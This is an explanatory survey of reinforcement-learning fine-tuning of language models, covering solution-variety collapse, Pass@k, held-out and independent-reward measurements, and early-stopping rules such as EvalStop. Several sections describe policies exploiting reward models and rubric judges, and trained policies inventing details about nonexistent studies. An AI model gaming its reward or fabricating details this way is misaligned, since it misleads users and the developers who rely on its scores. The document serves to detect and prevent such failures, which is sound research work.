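Dang and colleagues measured several kinds of variety in a small Gemma model's solutions while fine-tuning it on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and compared the final answers, the sequences of arithmetic operations and the overall meaning. All three became less varied as training went on. This was supervised fine-tuning, so a model may already have lost much of its variety before reinforcement learning begins.

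The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built five sets of tasks with many correct solutions, each with a checker that identifies which solution the model has found. In arithmetic puzzles and algebra, solutions count as different if they take a different route. In tasks such as colouring a graph, they count as different if the final answer differs. A change of wording never counts. The measure of variety is the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt represent different solutions:

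$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. For the two answers in the earlier example, this probability starts at 0.375 and falls to about 0.08 when the odds reach 24.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for eight passes over 384 problems of each type, using three training algorithms. Variety on new problems fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the programming tasks, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms it could do so for as few as 22. The checker was exact, so a faulty reward can't explain the loss.

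They then tested a remedy that stores one example of each correct solution the policy finds and keeps training on all of them equally. Both accuracy and variety improved. When they instead trained on each stored solution in proportion to how often the policy found it, the policy kept less variety, with no overall difference in accuracy. This supports the explanation that common solutions crowd out rare ones because training reinforces the common ones more often.

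A model's answers to a single prompt can also become less varied in content. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward depended only on whether the output had the right format, so the choice of name did not affect it. Before training, the model already chose "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Training with DPO reduced variety, and reduced it more when the model generated new answers during training than when it learned from a fixed set.

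Variety of one kind is weak evidence of other kinds, or of how well a model has learned. For example, the Llama model that Rahman and colleagues trained on eight problems varied its reasoning while repeating memorized final answers.

Recent commercial models also repeat themselves. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems with several solutions each and sampled eight answers to each problem. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. The result can't show how much of this repetition came from reinforcement learning, because there is no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

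### What Pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Differentiating with respect to p gives the marginal value of a small improvement:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For k = 1, the marginal value is 1 whatever the model's success rate. For k = 256, it is enormous on problems that the model almost never solves and practically zero on the rest:

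| Success rate per try | Pass@256 | Marginal value at k = 256 | Chance that eight rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 256 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 198 | 99.2% |
| 1% | 92.4% | 19.7 | 92.3% |
| 5% | 99.9998% | 0.0005 | 66.3% |
| 12.5% | Practically 100% | 0.0000000000004 | 34.4% |

Pass@k on a prompt depends only on the total probability of success, so it doesn't fall when answer a replaces answer b. It falls when success becomes more uneven across problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its Pass@1 is 50% and Pass@2 is 75%. If it then settles on one approach that always solves the first problem and never the second, Pass@1 stays at 50%, but Pass@2 falls to 50%. Dang and colleagues saw this pattern during supervised fine-tuning, as success rates on individual problems moved towards 0% or 100%.

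### Twenty passes over the same problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed this process while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. They sampled eight rollouts each time a problem came up and used no KL penalty.

During the first five passes, success on the training problems and accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose together. Over the next 15 passes, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06% while test accuracy stayed at around 72%, so the prompt gap widened by about eight points. The trends clearly differ, but the two levels aren't directly comparable, since the test score was higher than the training score at the fifth pass.

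The model trained more and more on problems it could already solve. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16.0% early in the run to 64.3% by the end.

The effect on variety appeared on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average Pass@1 on these tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The later passes made the model worse for someone who samples many answers and can check them, with almost no gain for someone who samples only one.

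These final scores match the paper's results for REINFORCE, which keeps reinforcing correct answers even on prompts where all eight rollouts are right. GRPO drops those prompts, yet its Pass@256 also ended below the untrained model's on all four tests in the paper. On MATH-500, it fell from 96.2% to 93.0%.

Chen and colleagues call the later training *overtraining*, meaning updates on problems that can no longer improve the chosen measure. But the number of passes and updates rose together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeating problems from that of training for longer. Training for just as long on new problems might have caused a similar fall in Pass@256. Chen and colleagues report one run per method, and two sets of scores for the same baseline differ by up to about a point, so small differences in the results may be noise.

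### Which problems still benefit from training?

The marginal value formula suggests that only problems with no correct rollouts are worth training on for Pass@256. One correct rollout in eight implies a success rate of about 12.5%, which already makes Pass@256 almost 100%. Chen and colleagues tested this by restricting updates to problems with zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts. Training only on problems with zero correct rollouts raised Pass@256 above the untrained model's level on difficult tests. Pass@256 tended to decline more when the training problems had more correct rollouts.

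Ordinary GRPO assigns no penalty when all eight rollouts fail. An algorithm that does can only make the sampled mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones the policy has not yet sampled.

The experiment doesn't establish that saturation causes the difference. Training on problems with zero successes only discourages answers, while training on problems with eight successes only reinforces them. The type of update could explain the trend just as well as the problems' remaining room for improvement. The formula also measures the value of improving on the training problem itself, whereas the tests use other problems. Practising a method on a solved problem might still help the model with an unsolved one.

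The researchers turned the idea into a method called *Bayesian Boundary Gating*. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a problem's success rate, as the last column of the table shows, so the method averages the marginal value over all the rates that could have produced the observed result. With a uniform prior, m successes in n rollouts give the weight

$$u(m;n,k) = k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

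For eight rollouts and k = 256, nearly 97% of the total weight falls on problems with zero successes. The main experiments used a milder setting of k = 16, which gives weights of 6.00, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19 to problems with zero, one, two and three successes. Problems with four or more have very little weight, and the method drops them from the update. It also gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones, so the fairest comparison is with a baseline that does the same without gating:

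| Training | OlympiadBench Pass@1 | OlympiadBench Pass@256 | MinervaMath Pass@1 | MinervaMath Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Baseline, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Baseline, 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Gating kept Pass@256 at about its original level but lowered Pass@1 by one to two points. On AIME 2025, a harder competition test, it raised Pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. A simpler rule, which dropped only problems with six or more successes, recovered most of the loss on these two tests, with Pass@256 of 77.2% and 80.8%. The policy must still answer a problem eight times before gating can drop it, which limits the computation saved.

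### Does a falling Pass@k mean lost ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several families of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On MinervaMath, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained counterpart by about nine points at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

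Lucky guesses don't explain much of the untrained model's success on the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although the evidence comes from a small sample. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

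Chen and colleagues reply that a model can gain new abilities even when it solves fewer problems in total. They checked which of 976 problems from three tests a model could solve at least once in 256 tries. The untrained model solved 711 and failed on 265. After 20 passes, the trained model could solve 38 of those 265, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711. The number of newly solved problems peaked at 70 after two passes, while losses built up later.

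Many of the gains may be due to chance. One success in 256 tries after training and none before is weak evidence of a gain, because a model that hadn't changed would be just as likely to have one success before and none after. If an unchanged model had five successes in total, the chance that all five would come after training is about 3%. Three of the 38 gains had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. A second set of 256 answers from the untrained model would show how many problems appear to be gained or lost through sampling alone.

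The losses are therefore much better supported than the gains, but neither proves that an ability has appeared or vanished. If a problem's success rate per try drops from 2% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls from 99% to 23%, yet the trained model can still solve the problem, just one-twentieth as often. Likewise, a problem that seems newly solvable may have been solvable before training, but less often. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so "can solve" has to mean within a realistic number of tries.

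On this evidence, Yue and colleagues are right that ordinary training often reduces the total number of problems a model solves within a realistic budget. But a lower total doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model can do. Chen and colleagues' best evidence against that stronger claim is their run restricted to problems with no successes, which raised the total.

### What lost variety does to reward exploitation

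The derivation for two correct answers also applies to a correct answer and an exploit that earns the same reward. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time. One step of size 1 raises the ratio of correct answers to exploits from 30 to about 37. If the exploit starts out more common, the ratio shifts towards the exploit instead.

Results from Prime Intellect and from Lyu and colleagues support the idea that starting frequency matters, but neither study measured how exploitation changes when a policy loses variety during training. The two effects below are inferences from the mechanism.

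Lost variety could make exploitation harder to reverse. Once an exploit dominates, a group of eight answers may contain no genuine solution. Even if the developers then repaired the checker, training would have few correct answers to reinforce.

Lost variety could also prevent exploitation, because a policy that has settled on a correct answer samples fewer new exploits. If an exploit's frequency falls from one answer in 500 to one in 5,000, its expected number of appearances over 100 visits to a prompt, with eight rollouts per visit, drops from 1.6 to 0.16. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the exploit is already common when the answers begin to narrow.

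Methods that preserve variety could therefore reinforce exploits if the checker is faulty. The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues would store an exploit the first time the checker accepted it, then train on it as often as on any genuine solution. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group. If seven rollouts gave the same correct answer and one used an exploit, the exploit would earn a reward of 8 and each correct answer about 1.14.

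## Which held-out measurements reveal which failure?

A developer can test a policy on the training prompts or on held-out prompts, and score the answers with the training reward or an independent reward, which gives four measurements. Independent reward on held-out prompts is the best single guide to whether training has worked, but it doesn't identify the cause of a failure. To distinguish memorized answers from reward exploitation, the developer also needs the other three measurements. If the held-out set is small, chance alone can move its scores by several points.

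### Four measurements

A simple model with invented numbers shows how each failure changes the four measurements. Suppose an AI judge accepts every correct answer and also a share e of the wrong ones. If the policy answers a share s of the prompts correctly, the two rewards are

$$\text{independent reward} = s, \qquad \text{training reward} = s + (1-s)\,e$$

Before training, s is 0.40 and e is 0.10 on all prompts. Healthy learning raises s to 0.70 on all prompts. Memorization raises s to 0.90, but only on the pool. A transferable exploit raises e to 0.90 on all prompts, because the policy has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

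| State of the policy | Pool, training reward | Pool, independent reward | Held-out, training reward | Held-out, independent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Healthy learning | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Memorized answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Transferable exploit | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Both failures | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

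Training reward on held-out prompts reveals memorization, since it stays at 0.46 when the policy memorizes. But an exploiting policy scores higher than one that learns healthily, 0.94 compared with 0.73, because the judge makes the same mistakes on held-out prompts.

Independent reward on the pool, by contrast, exposes the exploit but not memorization. Memorized answers score 0.90, above the 0.70 for healthy learning, because they are correct and even a perfect scorer would accept them.

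When both failures occur together, each shrinks the gap that would reveal the other. The prompt gap is only 0.05, because the exploit earns reward on new prompts that the policy can't solve. The reward gap on the pool is only 0.09, because memorized answers leave few wrong answers for the judge to accept. A developer with only the first three measurements would see high scores and small gaps, even though independent reward on held-out prompts had not improved.

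An exploit that works only on individual prompts in the pool would give values of 0.94, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.40. That pattern looks like memorization to anyone who uses only the training reward.

Real results are harder to interpret, because a healthy run can also leave a small prompt gap and the two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty. Measuring the untrained model on both sets lets the developer compare changes from that baseline instead of final levels. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, who recorded all four measurements, the two sets were about equally hard, since the judge model could solve 65.6% of the training half and 66.7% of the held-out half.

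### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested their policies with a held-out reward model. They split their human preference comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each, then trained policies against one model and scored the policies' answers with the other.

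The two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the higher score. This happened with policies of every size from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one comparison, the scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. The paper's usual prompt set held about 506,000 prompts, so if these runs used all of it, the divergence began within the first third of the first pass through the prompts.

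During the first pass, the policy answers each prompt before training on it, so the training prompts also serve as held-out prompts. The experiment therefore compares two scorers but provides little evidence about memorization.

Bai and colleagues warn that the result isn't conclusive because the two reward models may share errors. If the people who compared answers in both halves tended to prefer confident answers, both models would overrate confidence, and their scores would rise together as the policy became more confident. So agreement between the models is only weak evidence against reward exploitation, although divergence is good evidence of it.

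For a later model, Bai and colleagues also compared reward scores on held-out prompts with the choices of people who talked to the model. The scores predicted a much larger improvement than those choices showed. Much of the difference arose because, on held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had written, whereas each conversation in the human tests contained replies from the models under comparison. Held-out prompts can therefore mislead if they don't resemble the way people will use the model.

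### A held-out score every five steps

In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in several stages. The last stage used a learned reward model and 75,815 prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released. Every five steps, the team measured the reward model's score on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult, open-ended requests.

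The same reward model supplied the training reward, so this practice fills the two training-reward columns of the table. It could reveal memorization but not an exploit that works on new prompts. Memorization was the smaller risk in this run because, at 768 prompts per step, the policy had covered only about 29% of the pool by step 29, when the team took the final model.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, provided an independent measurement by comparing the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on the same benchmark. Over the last stage, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These win rates fill the column for independent reward on held-out prompts, but only at the start and end of the stage. If the team used the monitored scores to choose step 29, the final win rates may be slightly too high, because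 both come from the same prompts.

### Choosing an independent reward

An independent reward is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. As a precaution, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided one dataset into 20,000 prompts for training reward models, 10,000 for training policies and 1,000 for evaluation. Every ten steps, the policy answered 500 of the evaluation prompts, and all the reward models scored the answers. The independent reward was the average of two larger reward models. The researchers also checked it against judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed with it on about 86% of 444 pairs of answers.

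Scores from different reward models have no common zero or unit. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a shared set of answers, which removes differences in the zero point. Wang, Du and colleagues also put the scores on a common unit, by measuring them in standard deviations on a shared set. They could then calculate how much of the gain in training reward had no matching gain in independent reward:

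$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in independent reward}}{\text{gain in training reward}}$$

If training reward rises by two standard deviations and independent reward rises by one, this measure of divergence is 0.5. By the end of training, its average ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across the four pairings of policy and reward model. In one run, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, so the two rewards again agreed early and diverged later.

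Reward models also overrated policies from their own model family by an extra 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, so an independent scorer should come from a different family than the policy where possible. Independence also depends on how a developer uses the scorer. For example, one of the two reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues used as an independent reward supplied the training reward for Rufus-Air.

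A stronger scorer isn't enough to reveal reward exploitation if it follows the same flawed instructions as the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared the training judge's grades on held-out answers with those of an independent panel of three models. The judge and the panel used the same *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should include. When the training judge was weak, the panel could detect its mistakes. Of the medical rubric points that the judge had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

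With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Yet model judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, while those with a rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A second reward should therefore use both a different model and a different method, such as an overall comparison of two answers.

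An average score can also hide a serious fault that few prompts test for. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Policies trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% or 95% before reinforcement learning. Ordinary evaluation prompts rarely included such questions, so developers need separate tests for faults they expect the reward to encourage.

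### Keeping held-out prompts separate

Splitting prompts at random can put near-duplicates in both the training and held-out sets. If a program generates 1,000 arithmetic problems from one template, a random split mostly tests whether the policy can handle that template with new numbers. Splitting by *problem family* keeps all prompts from the same template, source text or puzzle type in the same set.

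In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, a random split would have suggested that training had worked, while a split by puzzle type would have shown how narrow the improvement was. To learn both, a developer can hold out some prompts of every type used in training and exclude other types from training entirely.

Exact word matching is an unreliable way to find near-duplicates. Chang and colleagues searched their supervised training data for copies of test problems in mathematics and science. A search for shared eight-word phrases found 26 matching pairs, and a search by meaning, followed by manual checks, found another 42. Automatic matching can also produce false matches. In one case, 11,874 training examples matched one programming test because they contained the same standard testing code. The team applied the same screening to its reinforcement learning prompts but couldn't rule out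 all leakage.

The base model may also have seen a test during pre-training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect rewards substantially raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics tests, while Llama and OLMo models barely improved. On tests that had probably leaked into Qwen's training data, the model also got better at completing the text of the newly solved problems from memory. Some of the gain may therefore come from better recall. Testing on problems written after the base model's training cutoff avoids this risk.

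Held-out prompts from the same source as the pool can also miss harm that appears on prompts from other sources. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model with rubric rewards on medical questions and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. Independent reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the reward optimized in training reached 72%. A test from another source can help find such harm, but measuring the prompt gap still requires held-out prompts that match the pool.

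### Rewording prompts from the pool

Developers can also test for memorization by rewording a prompt without changing its answer. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two language models became less accurate when researchers reworded science questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), GPT-4o also wrote versions that described the subject of a question indirectly instead of naming it. Both papers tested finished models on public benchmarks, but the method could be applied to a training pool.

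Rewording can make a question harder or less clear, so the test needs a comparison with held-out prompts. Suppose the same kind of rewording lowers accuracy from 95% to 80% on the training prompts and from 62% to 58% on held-out prompts. Only the extra 11-point drop on the training prompts suggests memorization.

A policy might also repeat the memorized answer when a problem is reworded. A stricter test is to change the numbers so that the correct answer changes too. If the policy still gives the old answer, memorization is the most likely explanation.

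### Variety as a fifth measurement

The four scores don't measure how varied the answers are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case of deployed AI agents whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of their output fell by a factor of 6.5. Those agents were not in training, but the case shows that accuracy can stay nearly constant even when variety drops sharply.

Comparing how varied a model's answers are on training prompts and on held-out prompts can help detect the effect of repeated training. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 200 steps. Its answers became more alike on both sets of prompts, but more so on the training prompts. The reasoning fell into no more than two patterns for 45% of the training prompts, compared with 22%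 of the held-out prompts.

They turned this difference into a test of whether a model has trained on a prompt. The model answers the prompt several times, and the test counts the character or word changes needed to turn each answer into the most similar other answer. It adjusts these counts for length, then averages the smallest ones. Given one trained and one unseen prompt, the test would pick out the trained one about 70% of the time, averaged over eight models. The test is too unreliable to judge a single prompt, but its average over hundreds of prompts could be useful.

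For some of those models, the trained and unseen prompts came from different sources, so the type of problem may explain part of the difference. Holding out prompts from the same source avoids this difficulty.

A policy's answers can become less varied within each prompt or across prompts. If repeated answers to one prompt become alike, the policy has converged on a way of answering it, which may be good. If answers to unrelated prompts start to share phrases or structure, the policy may have learned a template that earns high reward. An independent reward is still needed to tell whether either change is harmful, and pass@k can show whether the policy has lost solutions.

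### How many held-out prompts are enough?

A score on a few hundred prompts varies by chance. If a policy answers a share p of n prompts correctly, the *standard error*, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

At 72% accuracy on 500 prompts, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a fall to 71%, or five fewer correct prompts, isn't evidence that the policy has become worse. If two versions of the policy answered separate sets of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 2.8 points.

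Testing both versions on the same prompts gives a more precise comparison, because difficult prompts affect both scores equally. Only the prompts on which the results differ then matter. If b prompts change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

With 15 losses and 10 gains, accuracy falls by one point, or one standard error, which could easily be chance. With 20 losses and five gains, it falls by three points, or about three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a decline. If the two accuracies were measured on separate sets of prompts, a three-point fall would be only about one standard error.

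Detecting a one-point fall at two standard errors would take about 16,000 prompts per version if each version is tested on a separate set. If both versions are tested on the same prompts and results change on only 5% of them, about 2,000 prompts are enough.

Comparing results prompt by prompt can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models failed more and more of the problems they had previously solved while overall accuracy levelled off. This can happen even on problems the model has mastered, because training on other prompts still changes the model.

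Some of these changes are noise. Sampling several answers per problem reduces the noise but doesn't make up for having few problems. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Chang and colleagues treated declines of 2.6 and 2.8 points on two AIME tests as meaningless because they amounted to less than one problem.

Tan and colleagues typically found differences of about one point between repeat training runs. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce such differences, so comparing two training methods requires several runs of each.

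### A final set for the chosen model

Developers usually test many versions of a policy during training and keep the one that scores highest. That score is too high on average, because a version can come out on top partly by luck. If 20 versions were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of two points, the highest score would overstate the true accuracy by about 3.7 points on average. Versions tested on the same prompts tend to have correlated errors, so the real bias would be smaller.

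The remedy is to use one held-out set to monitor training and choose a version, and a separate final set that nobody scores until a version has been chosen. If developers return to training because they dislike the final result, that set has also influenced the choice, and they need a new final set.

Choosing the model version with the highest independent reward also favours versions that benefit from errors in that reward, although much more weakly than training on it would. Human graders or a third scorer can provide a less biased final test.

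### When the scorer changes the verdict

Even a checker that compares numbers must first find the final answer in the policy's response. A small 2026 experiment shows how much this step can matter. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 100 school mathematics problems with different rewards, using one random seed per reward.

One run rewarded correct answers only if they appeared inside special tags. By that measure, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%. But when the checker took the last number in the response as the answer, accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The share of responses with the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. If accuracy within tagged responses had not changed, the extra tags would still have produced about two-thirds of the apparent gain.

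Another run treated the last number in each response as the answer during training. Graded this way, accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. But in the same run, accuracy fell from 46% to 32% when the model always chose its most probable next token and another language model checked the answers.

This comparison changed both the scorer and the way the model produced its answers, so it can't show how much each contributed to the decline. The decline was also only seven problems out of 50, or 14 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference would be nearly ten points without pairing the results by problem. A single seed can't show whether another run would give the same result. Developers can avoid some of this ambiguity by fixing the scorer, the rule for finding answers and the sampling method before training, then testing the untrained model the same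 way.

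## When should training stop, and how should prompts be reused?

The best signal for stopping is a trusted, independent score on held-out prompts. Once this score has clearly fallen or stopped rising, the developer should end the run and return to the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that scored highest. Signals that don't need a trusted score are easier to collect, but each misses at least one kind of failure. Some changes let a run continue for longer. Rewording or combining prompts can delay overfitting, and retraining the reward model can reduce reward exploitation, but neither can replace the other.

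| Stop when | Needs | Can catch | Too early if | Too late if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set number of passes is complete | A limit from similar runs | Memorization | The pool still has more to teach | Exploitation starts in the first pass |
| KL distance reaches a budget | The starting model's probabilities | Large changes of any kind | Real improvement needs a large change | A small change does harm |
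| Training reward levels off | Training reward only | A pool with nothing left to teach | New problems would still improve | An exploit keeps raising the reward |
| Training reward on held-out prompts levels off | Matching held-out prompts | Memorization | Harder tests would still improve | The exploit works on new prompts |
| Independent reward on held-out prompts falls | A trusted scorer and held-out prompts | Memorization that does harm, and exploitation | The fall is noise or temporary | Evaluations are rare |

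### Passes and KL distance

A limit on passes over the prompts is the easiest rule to apply but the hardest to transfer to other setups. Tan and colleagues found 25 passes safe for Qwen models, so 25 is a reasonable first limit for a similar model and prompt pool, but it does not protect against a faulty reward.

A KL budget stops the run once the policy has moved a set distance from its starting point, which has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. The right distance is hard to choose. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out examples. Accuracy was 50.0% at step 15, 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, while training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The KL distance at step 45 was only about 0.007, so even a budget of 0.01 would have stopped the run too late.

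The fall on 84 examples is only slightly more than two standard errors, but a larger test supports it. On 320 held-out examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that the untrained model had got right, and got only four right that the untrained model had got wrong. The trained model's answers also contained more citations and legal jargon.

By contrast, in the iterated RLHF experiments described below, some policies kept a positive independent reward up to a KL distance of about 200. Part of this difference may come from units, because some training software reports KL distance per token, while some studies measure it over whole answers. A KL budget is therefore useful only if it comes from an earlier run with the same kind of model, reward and measurement.

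### When training reward levels off

Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose stopping when the latest gain in training reward is small compared with the total gain:

$$\frac{\bar r_t-\bar r_{t-k}}{\bar r_t-\bar r_1}\le\delta$$

Here r̄_t is the average reward at step t, k is the number of steps to look back, and δ is a threshold. If reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.80, with 0.02 of that gain in the last k steps, the ratio is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 would stop the run. This ratio can be computed during training, unlike the saturation step, which depends on the highest reward in the whole run. The developer chooses k and δ, and the paper reports no runs stopped by this rule.

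Ghosh and colleagues conclude that training beyond 70–80% of one pass through the data brings negligible gains. Their evidence is the reward curves of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. In each run, reward rose slowly for the first tenth of training, quickly for the next tenth, and very little afterwards.

An earlier version of the work suggests stopping much sooner. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, put the point of convergence at about 40% of a pass and recommended stopping 20–30% of the way through training. The training term in their fitted curve is proportional to

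$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-39.875(t-0.1)}}$$

where t runs from 0 to 1 over the run. At t = 0.2, this term has reached 98% of its maximum, which fits the earlier recommendation better. The later figure of 70–80% may be a confusion, since the same paper also gives 70–80% as the share of the reward gain that comes before the plateau.

Neither version measured accuracy on held-out problems, so they show when training reward stopped rising but not whether stopping there preserved quality. The recommended stopping points also fall within the first pass, so they provide little evidence about repeated prompts. In the one-problem experiments, Qwen's test accuracy kept rising after training reward levelled off, so stopping at that point would have been too early. Continuing to train because reward is still rising, when accuracy is falling, is a worse error. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's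 book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

A related rule stops training when GRPO has little left to learn from. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) measures the share of prompt groups in which the answers received different rewards. Training stops when that share averages 5% or less over a pass, or at 150 steps if that doesn't happen first. This rule suits a right-or-wrong checker, but it would almost never stop a run early with a continuous reward model, whose scores rarely tie.

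### When held-out training reward levels off

Testing the model on held-out prompts shows when further training improves it only on the training pool. Stopping at that point could have ended the 20-pass run that Chen and colleagues studied soon after the fifth pass and saved most of the compute.

The best stopping point depends on the test. On harder problems, single-try accuracy can keep rising longer while Pass@k falls, so a developer who plans to sample many answers should track both. The stopping rule can also end training too late if an exploit works on new prompts.

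### EvalStop

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested a rule that ends a run when the independent reward drops from one evaluation to the next twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. They designed it for cloud platforms, where ending a bad run frees processors for other customers.

The EvalStop rule was tested in a simulator, with no real training. Each simulation had 200 fine-tuning jobs, about 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, independent reward peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising apart from noise. EvalStop received a score after every 15% of a run, but no information about which kind of run it was.

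| Rule | Share of stops that were correct | Share of exploiting runs stopped | Reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% progress | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as the share of healthy RLHF runs each rule stopped. That can't be right, because a rule that stops every RLHF run must stop all the healthy ones. The numbers fit if the column also counts simpler kinds of fine-tuning job. In that case, EvalStop stopped about 2.4% of healthy RLHF runs, which is still very few.

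The same correction raises the loss rule's figure to about 39%, almost equal to its 38.3% for exploiting runs, so the rule did no better than chance. This result was likely because the simulator gave both kinds of run the same pattern of training loss.

Early stopping saved 24.1% of the planned compute when runs were evaluated every 5% of their length, compared with 9.9% when they were evaluated every 15%. Less frequent evaluation requires lower patience, which is the number of consecutive declines needed to stop a run. With evaluations every 15%, only a few remain after the peak, so a patience of four stopped an average of only two jobs per simulation, compared with 93 for a patience of two.

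EvalStop's main weakness is that it counts every decline, however small. Two declines in a row were rare in the simulator because healthy runs kept improving, but they would be common in a real run that has merely levelled off. If ten scores vary independently around a constant level, the chance of at least two declines in a row is about 77%.

Noise also makes EvalStop less accurate when quality really changes. When the simulated scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, EvalStop missed 11% of exploiting runs, and 9% of its stops were wrong. At 0.12, it missed 30%, and 19% of its stops were wrong.

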